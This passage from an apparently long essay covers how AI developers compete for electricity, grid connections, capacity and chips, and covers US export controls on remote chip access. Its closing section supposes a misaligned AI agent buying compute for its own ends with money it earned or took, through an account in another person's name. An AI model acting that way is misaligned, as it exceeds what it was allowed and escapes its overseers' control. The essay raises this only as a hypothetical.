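SemiAnalysis estimates that a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 GB300s, which is roughly 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. (If the 50 megawatts leaves out some of the cooling, the figure is perhaps a fifth higher, which changes little.) At $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs $0.20 per GPU-hour, compared with a rent of about $10 for the newest chips in late 2026. If the price of power tripled, an hour of computing would cost $0.40 more, an increase of 4%.

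One megawatt-hour runs 500 such accelerators for an hour, which brings in $5,000 in rent. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per ton of metal. If a ton sells for $3,000, each megawatt-hour brings in about $210, and the smelter still has to pay for raw materials and workers. An electricity price high enough to close the smelter would hardly affect the data center, even if rents fell by half.

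*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models when energy costs hold a developer back. The developer chooses a level of capability *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the frontier. Reaching *x* takes compute of *x*^(1+α), and energy use is proportional to compute. If the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed, the developer pushes toward the frontier even when the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels. If value grows more slowly, energy costs limit how far it goes. Competition can also make developers more sensitive to energy costs by cutting their profit margins.

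Even in the second case, the effect is small as long as chips cost so much more than power. Suppose capability *x* is worth *V* × *x* and takes *x*² units of compute, each costing *c* for chips and electricity together. Profit is highest at *x* = *V* / 2*c*. Tripling the power price raises *c* by 4%, so the developer aims for about 4% less capability and buys nearly 8% less compute.

Waiting for power costs an AI developer far more than paying a high price for it. At $5 per GPU-hour, a 50-megawatt cluster earns about $1.05 billion a year and uses $44 million of electricity. If the chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse, the developer would do better to pay ten times the normal power price for a year than to wait a year for a cheap connection. AI companies therefore compete mainly over how soon they can get power, and much less over its price.

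### How a large site gets connected

A developer that wants several hundred megawatts usually starts with the local utility. The utility and the regional grid operator study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can serve the site, and the project waits its turn in the interconnection queue. The study lists the upgrades needed, and the utility then orders equipment such as transformers, which can take years to arrive. The developer signs a contract committing it to minimum payments, and the city or county has to approve the buildings. A project can stall at any of these steps, each of which is controlled by a different organization.

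Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building a data center, so a developer that needs one site may apply for five and build on whichever gets power first. Each of the five utilities then plans for a customer that will probably go elsewhere. The extra applications lengthen the queue for everyone and make the shortage look worse than it is.

American authorities have not agreed on who should control the queue. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets and long-distance transmission, while the states regulate sales to final customers, which include data centers. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked FERC to speed up connections for large users and argued that FERC had the authority to do it, according to the law firm White & Case. In June 2026 FERC ordered the regional grid operators it oversees to justify their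 rules or propose new ones. In its order to PJM, the largest of them, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. That definition would cover a single cluster of 24,000 GB300s.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wanted a strict queue that kept large users off the grid until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. PJM's board chose to let them connect if they either brought their own capacity or accepted power cuts when supply was short. FERC rejected the monitor's complaint about this, RTO Insider reported. In November, PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other grid operators'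 proposals focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

A one-year study would shorten the wait for an answer, but not for a transformer or for any new power plant the study shows is needed.

### Building a power plant next door

A developer can avoid part of the queue by generating its own electricity. Gas turbines are the usual choice, but buyers wait even longer for them than for transformers. Manufacturers take paid reservations for future production slots, so a rich buyer can secure a place in line, but the factories still build a limited number of turbines a year. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but produce more expensive power, though by the arithmetic above, a developer can ignore the extra cost.

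In 2024, xAI set up Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that Anthropic now rents from SpaceX, faster than the local grid could supply it, so it ran gas turbines on the site. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, counted about 35 turbines operating without air-pollution permits. xAI had relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. Money had let the company start the turbines quickly, but it still needed official permission to keep running them, and that July the county health department granted a permit for 15.

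A data center can also be built beside an existing or new power plant and draw from the grid only what the plant cannot supply. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new types of service for such sites. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide to the order, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, describes two. Under one, the data center reserves a fixed amount of grid power, and PJM secures generating capacity only for that amount. Under the other, the data center takes whatever power the grid can spare and loses supply before customers with firm service. Either could let a developer avoid expensive upgrades and long delays. In June 2026 FERC accepted some of PJM's detailed rules for these services and rejected others, according to the National Law Review.

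Accepting interruptions costs a data center much less than waiting for power. If the grid cuts it off for 100 hours a year and it has no backup, it loses about 1% of its annual rent, whereas waiting a year costs it all of that year's rent.

### How a capacity market works

PJM coordinates the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. It runs one market for electricity as people use it and another for capacity, which is a promise to be available on the days when demand is highest or plants fail. A power plant earns capacity payments even if PJM hardly ever needs it to run. PJM buys capacity in auctions, each covering a year that begins in June.

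1. PJM forecasts peak demand, including new data centers, and adds a reserve large enough that it expects a shortage only once in ten years. For 2028/29 this came to 156,013 megawatts.
2. It credits each plant with the output it can count on at the riskiest times, which is less than the plant's maximum.
3. Owners state the lowest price they will accept per megawatt per day. PJM limits these offers when a few owners control so much of the supply that they could push up the price.
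4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until they meet a demand curve that it drew in advance. The point where they meet sets one price, which every accepted plant receives.
5. PJM bills utilities and other electricity suppliers according to their customers' share of peak demand, and these companies pass the cost on to the customers.

Only sellers make offers in the auction, and a formula sets demand. A developer willing to pay ten times the going rate therefore cannot use the auction to get more power than a neighboring data center. If the auction doesn't secure enough supply, reserves are thinner for every customer.

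A small increase in demand can raise everyone's bill a lot. Suppose plants offer 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt per day, 30 at $50 and 20 at $200. If customers need 80 megawatts, the price is $50 for every megawatt and the total bill is $4,000 a day. If new data centers raise the need by a quarter, to 100 megawatts, PJM has to accept some of the most expensive offers. The price of every megawatt then rises to $200, and the bill grows fivefold to $20,000 a day.

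### PJM's record prices

Something similar has happened in PJM since 2024. The figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and "reserve" means the margin over forecast peak demand.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Value of capacity bought | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
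| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

PJM's auctions have had a price cap since the one for 2026. The cap grew out of an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and PJM later extended it. Prices in the July 2026 auction reached the cap, but the auction still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement. PJM's whole territory had missed its target only once before, in the previous auction. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed 525 megawatts.

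PJM simulated the July auction without the price cap. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the territory and to $776.69 in the zone around Chicago, and the total value rose by $13.3 billion, to $29.7 billion. The extra money bought only 77 more megawatts. The simulation reused owners' actual offers, and they might have offered more if they had expected a higher price. But the auction took place less than two years before the capacity was due, which is too little time to build most power plants. PJM normally allows more than three years. In the short run, higher capacity prices mostly made existing plants more profitable.

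Over a longer period, the cap may discourage new plants, as PJM warned. In the previous auction, according to PJM, owners of about 810 megawatts asked for more than the cap and sold nothing. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, put more weight on uncertainty. Investors hesitate because they cannot tell how much data-center demand will appear, and because PJM keeps considering major changes to the market. A plant takes decades to pay for itself, so a high price for one year does little to reassure its owner.

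### How much of the bill is due to data centers?

The market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or 38%, to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. It calculates such figures by comparing the actual result with what the auction would have cost without existing and expected data centers.

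Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM instead. Over six months, they and colleagues at SemiAnalysis rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They also blame the auction's design for much of a roughly 20% rise in power bills.

The two explanations overlap. In the small example, removing the data centers would have cut the bill from $20,000 to $4,000. Suppose, though, that PJM had wrongly credited the cheapest plants with 60 megawatts when they could reliably supply 70. Correcting that error would also have avoided the expensive plants and cut the bill to $5,000. Either cause seems to explain at least three quarters of the bill, because a small change in supply or demand changes the price a lot in a tight market. The monitor's figure is best read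 as what customers would have saved without the data centers, and a better model might also have saved much of the same money.

The capacity price matters little to data centers. At the cap, capacity costs a 2-kilowatt accelerator about 3 cents an hour, and without the cap it would have cost about 5 cents. For a household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand peaks, and whose utility buys all its capacity at the auction, capacity costs $32 a year at the 2024 price, $356 at the cap and $607 without it. The monitor estimates that the cap cut costs by $13.1 billion over the first two auctions it applied to, Utility Dive reports. The cap helped households, but it gave data centers the same discount per kilowatt, even though the higher price would have made little difference to them.

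### Making large users pay for new plants

In January 2026 the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House called for new power plants whose costs would fall on the large users that need them. PJM responded by proposing a one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes the current version, which PJM filed on 29 October after FERC had largely accepted an earlier one and suspended it for five months. PJM would take bids in March 2027 and sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the price in its simulation without the cap. PJM would then charge the cost to electricity suppliers in areas where large users' demand has grown.

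At the original target of about 6,800 megawatts, the purchase would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year. Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX nearly that much every month, so the AI industry could easily afford it. A 15-year contract also gives a plant's builder certainty that a one-year auction doesn't.

The target may shrink before PJM buys anything. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated it could fall to as little as 630 megawatts, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. The cut of some 6,200 megawatts, about 4% of the capacity PJM wants, would remove nine tenths of the shortfall. Some of the applications for data centers were probably speculative. Utilities may also have become more careful once their forecasts began to determine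 who would pay.

Developers can also buy their own capacity. In June 2026 PJM began matching large users with companies willing to build new plants or storage, under contracts that often last ten years or more, according to PJM (2026). Every megawatt that qualifies reduces the amount PJM has to buy. This is the part of PJM's capacity system where a developer's own offer counts, and where wealth and good credit give it the same advantage as in renting chips.

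### Who loses power first?

PJM's other proposal, called Connect and Manage, would have let large users connect before there was enough generation to serve them if they agreed to cut their use when supplies ran short. A data center that brought matching new generation would have been exempt. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate between customers (*FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026)).

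Texas runs most of its grid separately and has gone further. A state law of June 2025 applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in a grid emergency. The law also requires developers to pay at least $100,000 for the connection study and to disclose whether they have applied for the same project elsewhere in the state. The fee is trivial to a serious developer but may deter a few speculators. The disclosure rule is probably more useful, because it helps planners identify which applications to discount.

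Ohio uses long commitments to discourage speculative requests for electricity. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved special terms for new data centers above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85% of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then dropped from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Like cloud providers' take-or-pay contracts, the terms favor companies that can guarantee years of payments over start-ups that cannot.

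### Local consent

Neighbors object to data centers because of noise, water use, the loss of farmland and higher bills. In August 2025 St. Charles, a city in Missouri, stopped accepting applications for new data centers for a year. The same month the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center project that would have used city water. The developer continued the project outside the city limits with a cooling design that needed less water.

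Project Blue suggests that when one town refuses a data center, the developer usually builds it elsewhere. The developer loses months and may have to change the design, but it can pay for both. It has fewer options when the authority that refuses controls a whole grid. Ireland's grid operator effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centers in the early 2020s, and for several years money made no difference. In December 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new connections for data centers that supply enough generation or storage to match their demand, a condition developers can pay to meet.

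### The IEA's forecast

The IEA found that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world demand grew by 3%. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), it projected that data centers' use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, assuming governments carry out their stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

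At $100 per megawatt-hour, the extra 515 terawatt-hours would cost about $52 billion a year. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. The electricity would cost less than a tenth of their expected 2026 investment.

The IEA attributes the limits on growth to delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory. It found that planned projects in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and it expects some never to go ahead. Connected sites will go to developers that applied early, found spare capacity or supplied their own power, and the highest bidders may not be among them.

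### What the highest bidder can buy

Money has a different effect on each part of the power supply.

| What a developer needs | How suppliers or officials allocate it | What a higher offer achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity itself | Market prices and contracts | Outbids almost any other user |
| Capacity from PJM's auction | PJM buys for everyone and shares out the cost | Nothing |
| Capacity from a new plant | Private contracts | Secures the plant, once someone has built it |
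| Turbines and transformers | Order books, some with paid reservations | Reserves a later slot or buys an earlier one from another customer |
| A new grid connection | Queue and engineering study | Little, unless the developer brings generation or accepts interruptions |
| Local permission | Votes and planning decisions | Pays for design changes or a different site |

Electricity is easier to buy than chips, because an AI company can outbid almost anyone and the price barely affects its costs. A new grid connection is harder to buy than chips. During a chip shortage, a developer can offer more to a company that already has some, but a grid operator won't move an applicant to the front of the queue at any price.

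Money does help a developer buy a connection that somebody else already has. Bitcoin miners own large sites with working power supplies, and several have rented them to AI companies. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to pay about $9 billion in shares for one miner, Core Scientific, which had more than 1.3 gigawatts of power under contract and was already renting space to CoreWeave. Buying a miner lets a developer bid for a connection that the miner got by waiting in a queue, and the money goes to the miner's owners instead of the grid. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October, after several large investors argued that the price was too low.

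## When do governments overrule the highest bidder?

Unlike grid queues, which delay applicants of every nationality, export controls exclude buyers from certain countries, no matter how long they wait or how much they offer. The United States has used such controls since October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Until late 2026 they mostly covered the chips themselves, so a Chinese company with enough money could rent the same chips in a third country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocks much of this renting.

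### Who needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Remote access means using chips over the internet in a data center that someone else runs.

A seller now needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to any data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under the embargo, but China is the one with large AI developers. American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking about the data center's customers.

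The requirement also applies when the use of the chips changes. For example, if a data center buys chips for European customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license for the new use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

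Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up elsewhere. American companies' data centers there are exempt if the companies file regular reports. The remote-access controls exempt the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use to choose products and posts.

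The rule allows sellers to serve Chinese customers only if the bureau approves, and the bureau will review applications case by case.

### Twelve million units

The limit on unlicensed remote access is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 exceeds the export thresholds almost tenfold.

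Newer chips reach the limit much sooner, partly because they are faster at very low precision. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) lists the B300's 4-bit speed as 14,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that speed by 4 bits gives 56,000 units.

| Chip | First sold | Units per chip | Chips needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
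| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | 215 |

At 2026 prices, 758 H100s on a one-year contract cost about $16 million a year, and 215 B300s at late November's hourly rate cost about $20 million a year. A Chinese company with billions to spend can therefore rent only a small amount of computing power at one site without a license. The 215 B300s would draw less than half a megawatt, about a hundredth of what a typical large cluster draws.

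A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting a little in each of several places. The rule counts data centers as one if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese developer 600 H100s in each of two cities. Each site provides about 9.5 million units, under the limit. If the operator connects the sites so that jobs can move between them, they count as one data center with 19 million units, and the operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

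Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it, but it applies in the meantime.

### How money got around the earlier controls

Before November, Chinese developers could legally buy a lot of compute. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Even if a B200 counted for no more than an H100, Tencent's order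 would be about 20 times the new limit, and INF Tech's use would be about three times the limit.

American officials knew about the rentals and let them continue. Parekh argues that the government chose this system for good reason, because it kept customers dependent on American chips.

Some Chinese companies could also buy chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. This left doubt about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia still needed a license. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quoted an industry source who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such buyers in a year.

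On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department published guidance saying that companies with Chinese headquarters need a license for AI chips wherever their subsidiaries are. Its Bureau of Industry and Security told Quartz (2026) that it was only clarifying a requirement from 2023. If the requirement had applied all along, earlier unlicensed sales to those subsidiaries were illegal and nobody had stopped them. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised the administration for acting so late, according to BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*. Either way, the guidance did not require data centers to stop using the chips, so the buyers kept them.

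Other chips reached China despite a clear ban. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

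An innocent explanation is harder to find for OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, they nearly double the compute Chinese developers get from all other sources.

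Far fewer chips have reached China through licensed sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of certain chips to China and began to judge them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed these sales, less than a third of what Megaspeed alone bought. China's policy is probably part of the reason. According to Tan, Beijing has pushed its technology companies toward Chinese chips and responded coolly to the offer of H200s. A Chinese buyer may therefore need its own government's approval even if it has the money and an American license.

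### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers and lenders reacted before the 90 days were up. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), repeats a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The American server makers Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks put related loans on hold, and some data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

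The roughly 300 megawatts that Wallstreetcn described as needing new tenants would hold about 150,000 of the newest accelerators, which would rent for $6.6 billion a year at $5 per GPU-hour. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis' data, puts the value of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. The two figures are similar in size, but both trace back to SemiAnalysis, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

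Buyers who can still bid should benefit. In the earlier example with 100 chips and budgets of 600, 300 and 100, the price is 10 per chip. If a government bars the richest bidder, the other two have 400 to spend, so the price falls to 4 and they get 75 and 25 chips. The released capacity may have helped lower rents in late November, but it cannot have started the fall, which began in October for the B300.

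SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models in China and run them for users from data centers abroad. Running a finished model is easier under the new limit than training one, because a developer can spread the work over many small, unconnected sites.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. Tan explains that the bureau can do little about this because selling chips to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Chinese companies have probably preferred other countries so far because American intelligence agencies can more easily watch what happens on American soil.

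### Can the bureau enforce it?

The rule relies on data centers and chip sellers, which must carry out what the bureau calls robust due diligence on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Before the rule, providers mostly asked customers what their own lenders and fraud departments wanted to know. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train very large models, but in May 2026 Tan still described cloud access as largely unregulated.

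According to Tan, a developer can defeat the checks by dividing a training run among clusters that do not appear to be connected, hiding behind anonymous shell companies, or disguising its location with a private network. The bureau has limited means to catch this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that tracking hardware alone strains the bureau's resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in the licenses for H200s. Buyers in China must record who uses the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access, but chips can be transferred after import, and shell companies can conceal who benefits.

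Honest providers can also be tempted to accept suspicious buyers who offer more. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accelerators that would rent for $5 an hour, and a buyer that probably fronts for a Chinese developer offers $8. Accepting would bring in an extra $26 million a year. But if the bureau found out, it would block the provider's next chip order, which would have earned $200 million. The provider should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 13%. Losing access to future chips is probably the most effective penalty, since almost every large provider needs them and few could replace them with Chinese ones.

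Governments face a similar penalty. The bureau says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports, tightening licensing or lowering their standing in the American export system. Malaysia may lose chips for all its data centers because a few of them broke the rules, so its government has a reason to police them.

The mandatory check is also narrower than its name suggests, because it establishes only where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A criminal group that controls a company with genuine owners in Ireland would pass. So would any other customer with no link to an embargoed country, including those that providers might have safety reasons to refuse.

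### Does the bureau have the authority?

For years the bureau's position was that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The technology site Gear Live cites a lawyer's view that the Commerce Department has traditionally regulated goods in transit rather than access to them.

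The bureau seems to have drafted the rule to avoid this problem. The text regulates the chips and makes a license depend on what the data center will do with them, though some press accounts describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Tan notes that the bureau already had the power to attach conditions to chip exports but had not used it for this purpose. The legal case is weakest for chips that left the United States years ago without conditions. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of those earlier deployments significant but contestable.

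Critics also object to how the government made the rule. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations reported never having seen this before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department skipped the usual public notice and comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That act also exempts export rules from most ordinary court review, so companies will find the rule hard to challenge.

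Congress could settle the matter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would redefine exports to include remote access, which would give the bureau clear authority over data centers abroad and in the United States. As of that summer, it still needed the Senate's approval.

Tan also gives reasons to doubt that closing the route is wise. American agencies can lawfully collect information on foreigners from American cloud companies, so closing it would leave the United States knowing less about what Chinese developers are doing. It may also push Southeast Asian data centers toward Chinese chips, although China has few to export for now. China could also retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, and in 2025 it responded to an extension of American controls by restricting exports of rare earths. The main argument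 for closing the route is that banning the sale of a chip achieves little if the same buyer can rent it. That argument is strong for training large models, which needs only a fast connection to the chips, and weaker for weapons that must carry their own chips.

### The Pentagon's order against Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government came close to cutting off Anthropic, one of the country's largest buyers of compute. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

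Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military. Read literally, Hegseth's statement would have forced each of them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost nearly all its compute, however much it offered to pay.

The formal decision in early March was much narrower. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, which let it keep a supplier out of its own systems and contracts but not control the rest of a contractor's business. A cloud company could not use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, but it could still rent machines to Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers.

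Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws have different routes of appeal. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's statement and one of the two risk designations, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. These interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of some Pentagon work but free to buy compute.

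Anthropic's suppliers behaved as if the threat to its compute had passed. In May SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's most important contractors, leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1. Even so, a government that buys from every large cloud company can put pressure on a developer in a way that no rival bidder can, because a cloud company might drop a customer to protect its military contracts even if the law did not require it to.

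### First in line

Governments can also put one buyer ahead of the others without removing anyone from the market. During the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose main powers Congress has to renew every few years. He wanted to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but the act's best-established use is to make companies fill some orders before others.

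1. A federal agency, or a contractor working for it, marks an order as "rated" because it serves national defense. The law defines this broadly enough to include emergencies such as a pandemic.
2. The seller generally has to accept the order and deliver it ahead of unrated ones, even if other customers then get theirs late. An order with the highest rating, DX, also comes before one with the ordinary rating, DO.
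3. The seller may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one.
4. The seller passes the rating on to its own suppliers. A server maker with a rated order can place a rated order for memory.
5. Customers whose deliveries are late as a result generally cannot win damages from the seller.

A rated order for chips would affect other buyers differently than an export ban would. In the same example with 100 chips, suppose the government takes 40 at the old price of 10. The three bidders then spend their combined 1,000 on the other 60 chips, the price rises to 16.67, and they get 36, 18 and 6. Each loses 40% of its chips, and the richest still gets the most.

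During the pandemic, American vaccine makers with rated orders had priority for equipment such as filters and sterile bags. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to release raw materials that his company needed. The institute could afford the supplies, but suppliers had to fill the American orders first.

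The act applies to American companies in the AI supply chain, such as Nvidia, Micron and the large cloud providers, but not to TSMC's factories in Taiwan or to SK Hynix in South Korea. Nvidia could deliver its finished chips to the government first, but a rating would not oblige TSMC to make more of them.

### Buying tungsten to keep it from Germany

In the Second World War, Britain and the United States tried to win a similar contest by outbidding their enemy. Germany needed tungsten for the hard cutting tools in its arms factories and for armor-piercing shells. The Allied navies had cut it off from most sources other than the mines of Spain and Portugal, neutral countries that sold to both sides. The Allies bought the ore mainly to keep it from Germany.

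The bidding raised the price more than tenfold. Unlike the supply of advanced chips, the supply of ore grew quickly in response, because thousands of people left their farms to dig for it. The Allies then had to buy the extra ore as well. Mine owners profited from the competition and the Spanish government taxed the trade, so nobody on the selling side wanted either bidder to win outright. Germany had less money to spend than the Allies in both countries, but it still obtained hundreds of tons a year from each.

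The Allies made more progress when they stopped relying on price. In January 1944 the United States halted oil shipments to Spain, which had almost no oil of its own. In May Spain agreed to limit its tungsten exports to Germany to 20 tons a month at first and 40 tons from July, and the oil shipments resumed. Portugal, under heavy British pressure, stopped exporting tungsten altogether in June. The oil embargo was not the only cause, since Germany was clearly losing the war by then, which made it easier for both governments to give way.

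The American chip rule works more like the oil embargo than the Allied purchases. A data center in Malaysia may earn more from a Chinese tenant than from anyone else, and outbidding Chinese developers for every such building would be very expensive for American companies or taxpayers. But the data center's owner needs American chips for its next building, much as Spain needed oil, and the US government can withhold them at far less expense.

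## Could AI agents bid for compute on their own account?

So far the buyers of compute have been companies and governments. An AI agent could enter the market in three ways. It could buy compute for an owner, as when a programmer tells a coding agent to finish a job and rent the machines it needs. It could manage a budget inside a company, dividing money or GPU-hours among projects. Or it could be misaligned and buy compute for purposes nobody gave it.

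In each case the purchase requires money, an account with a provider, and a person or company that a court can hold to the contract.

| Case | Money | Account | Legal counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys for an owner | The owner's | The owner's, with limits the owner sets | The owner |
| Agent manages a company's budget | The company's | The company's | The company |
| Misaligned agent buys for its own ends | Whatever it has earned or taken | One in somebody else's name | Whoever holds the account |

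An AI system cannot be a party to the contract, because the law does not treat software as a person that can own money or sign a lease. An agent that buys for an owner or a company relies on their money and credit rating. It may compare more offers than a person would, but it can't bid more than that owner or company could.

A misaligned agent would be a new kind of bidder, since nobody would have set its budget. Its purchasing power would depend partly on what it could earn and partly on whose name was on the account.

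### What agents can already buy

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that carry out tasks for their users, including shopping. OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

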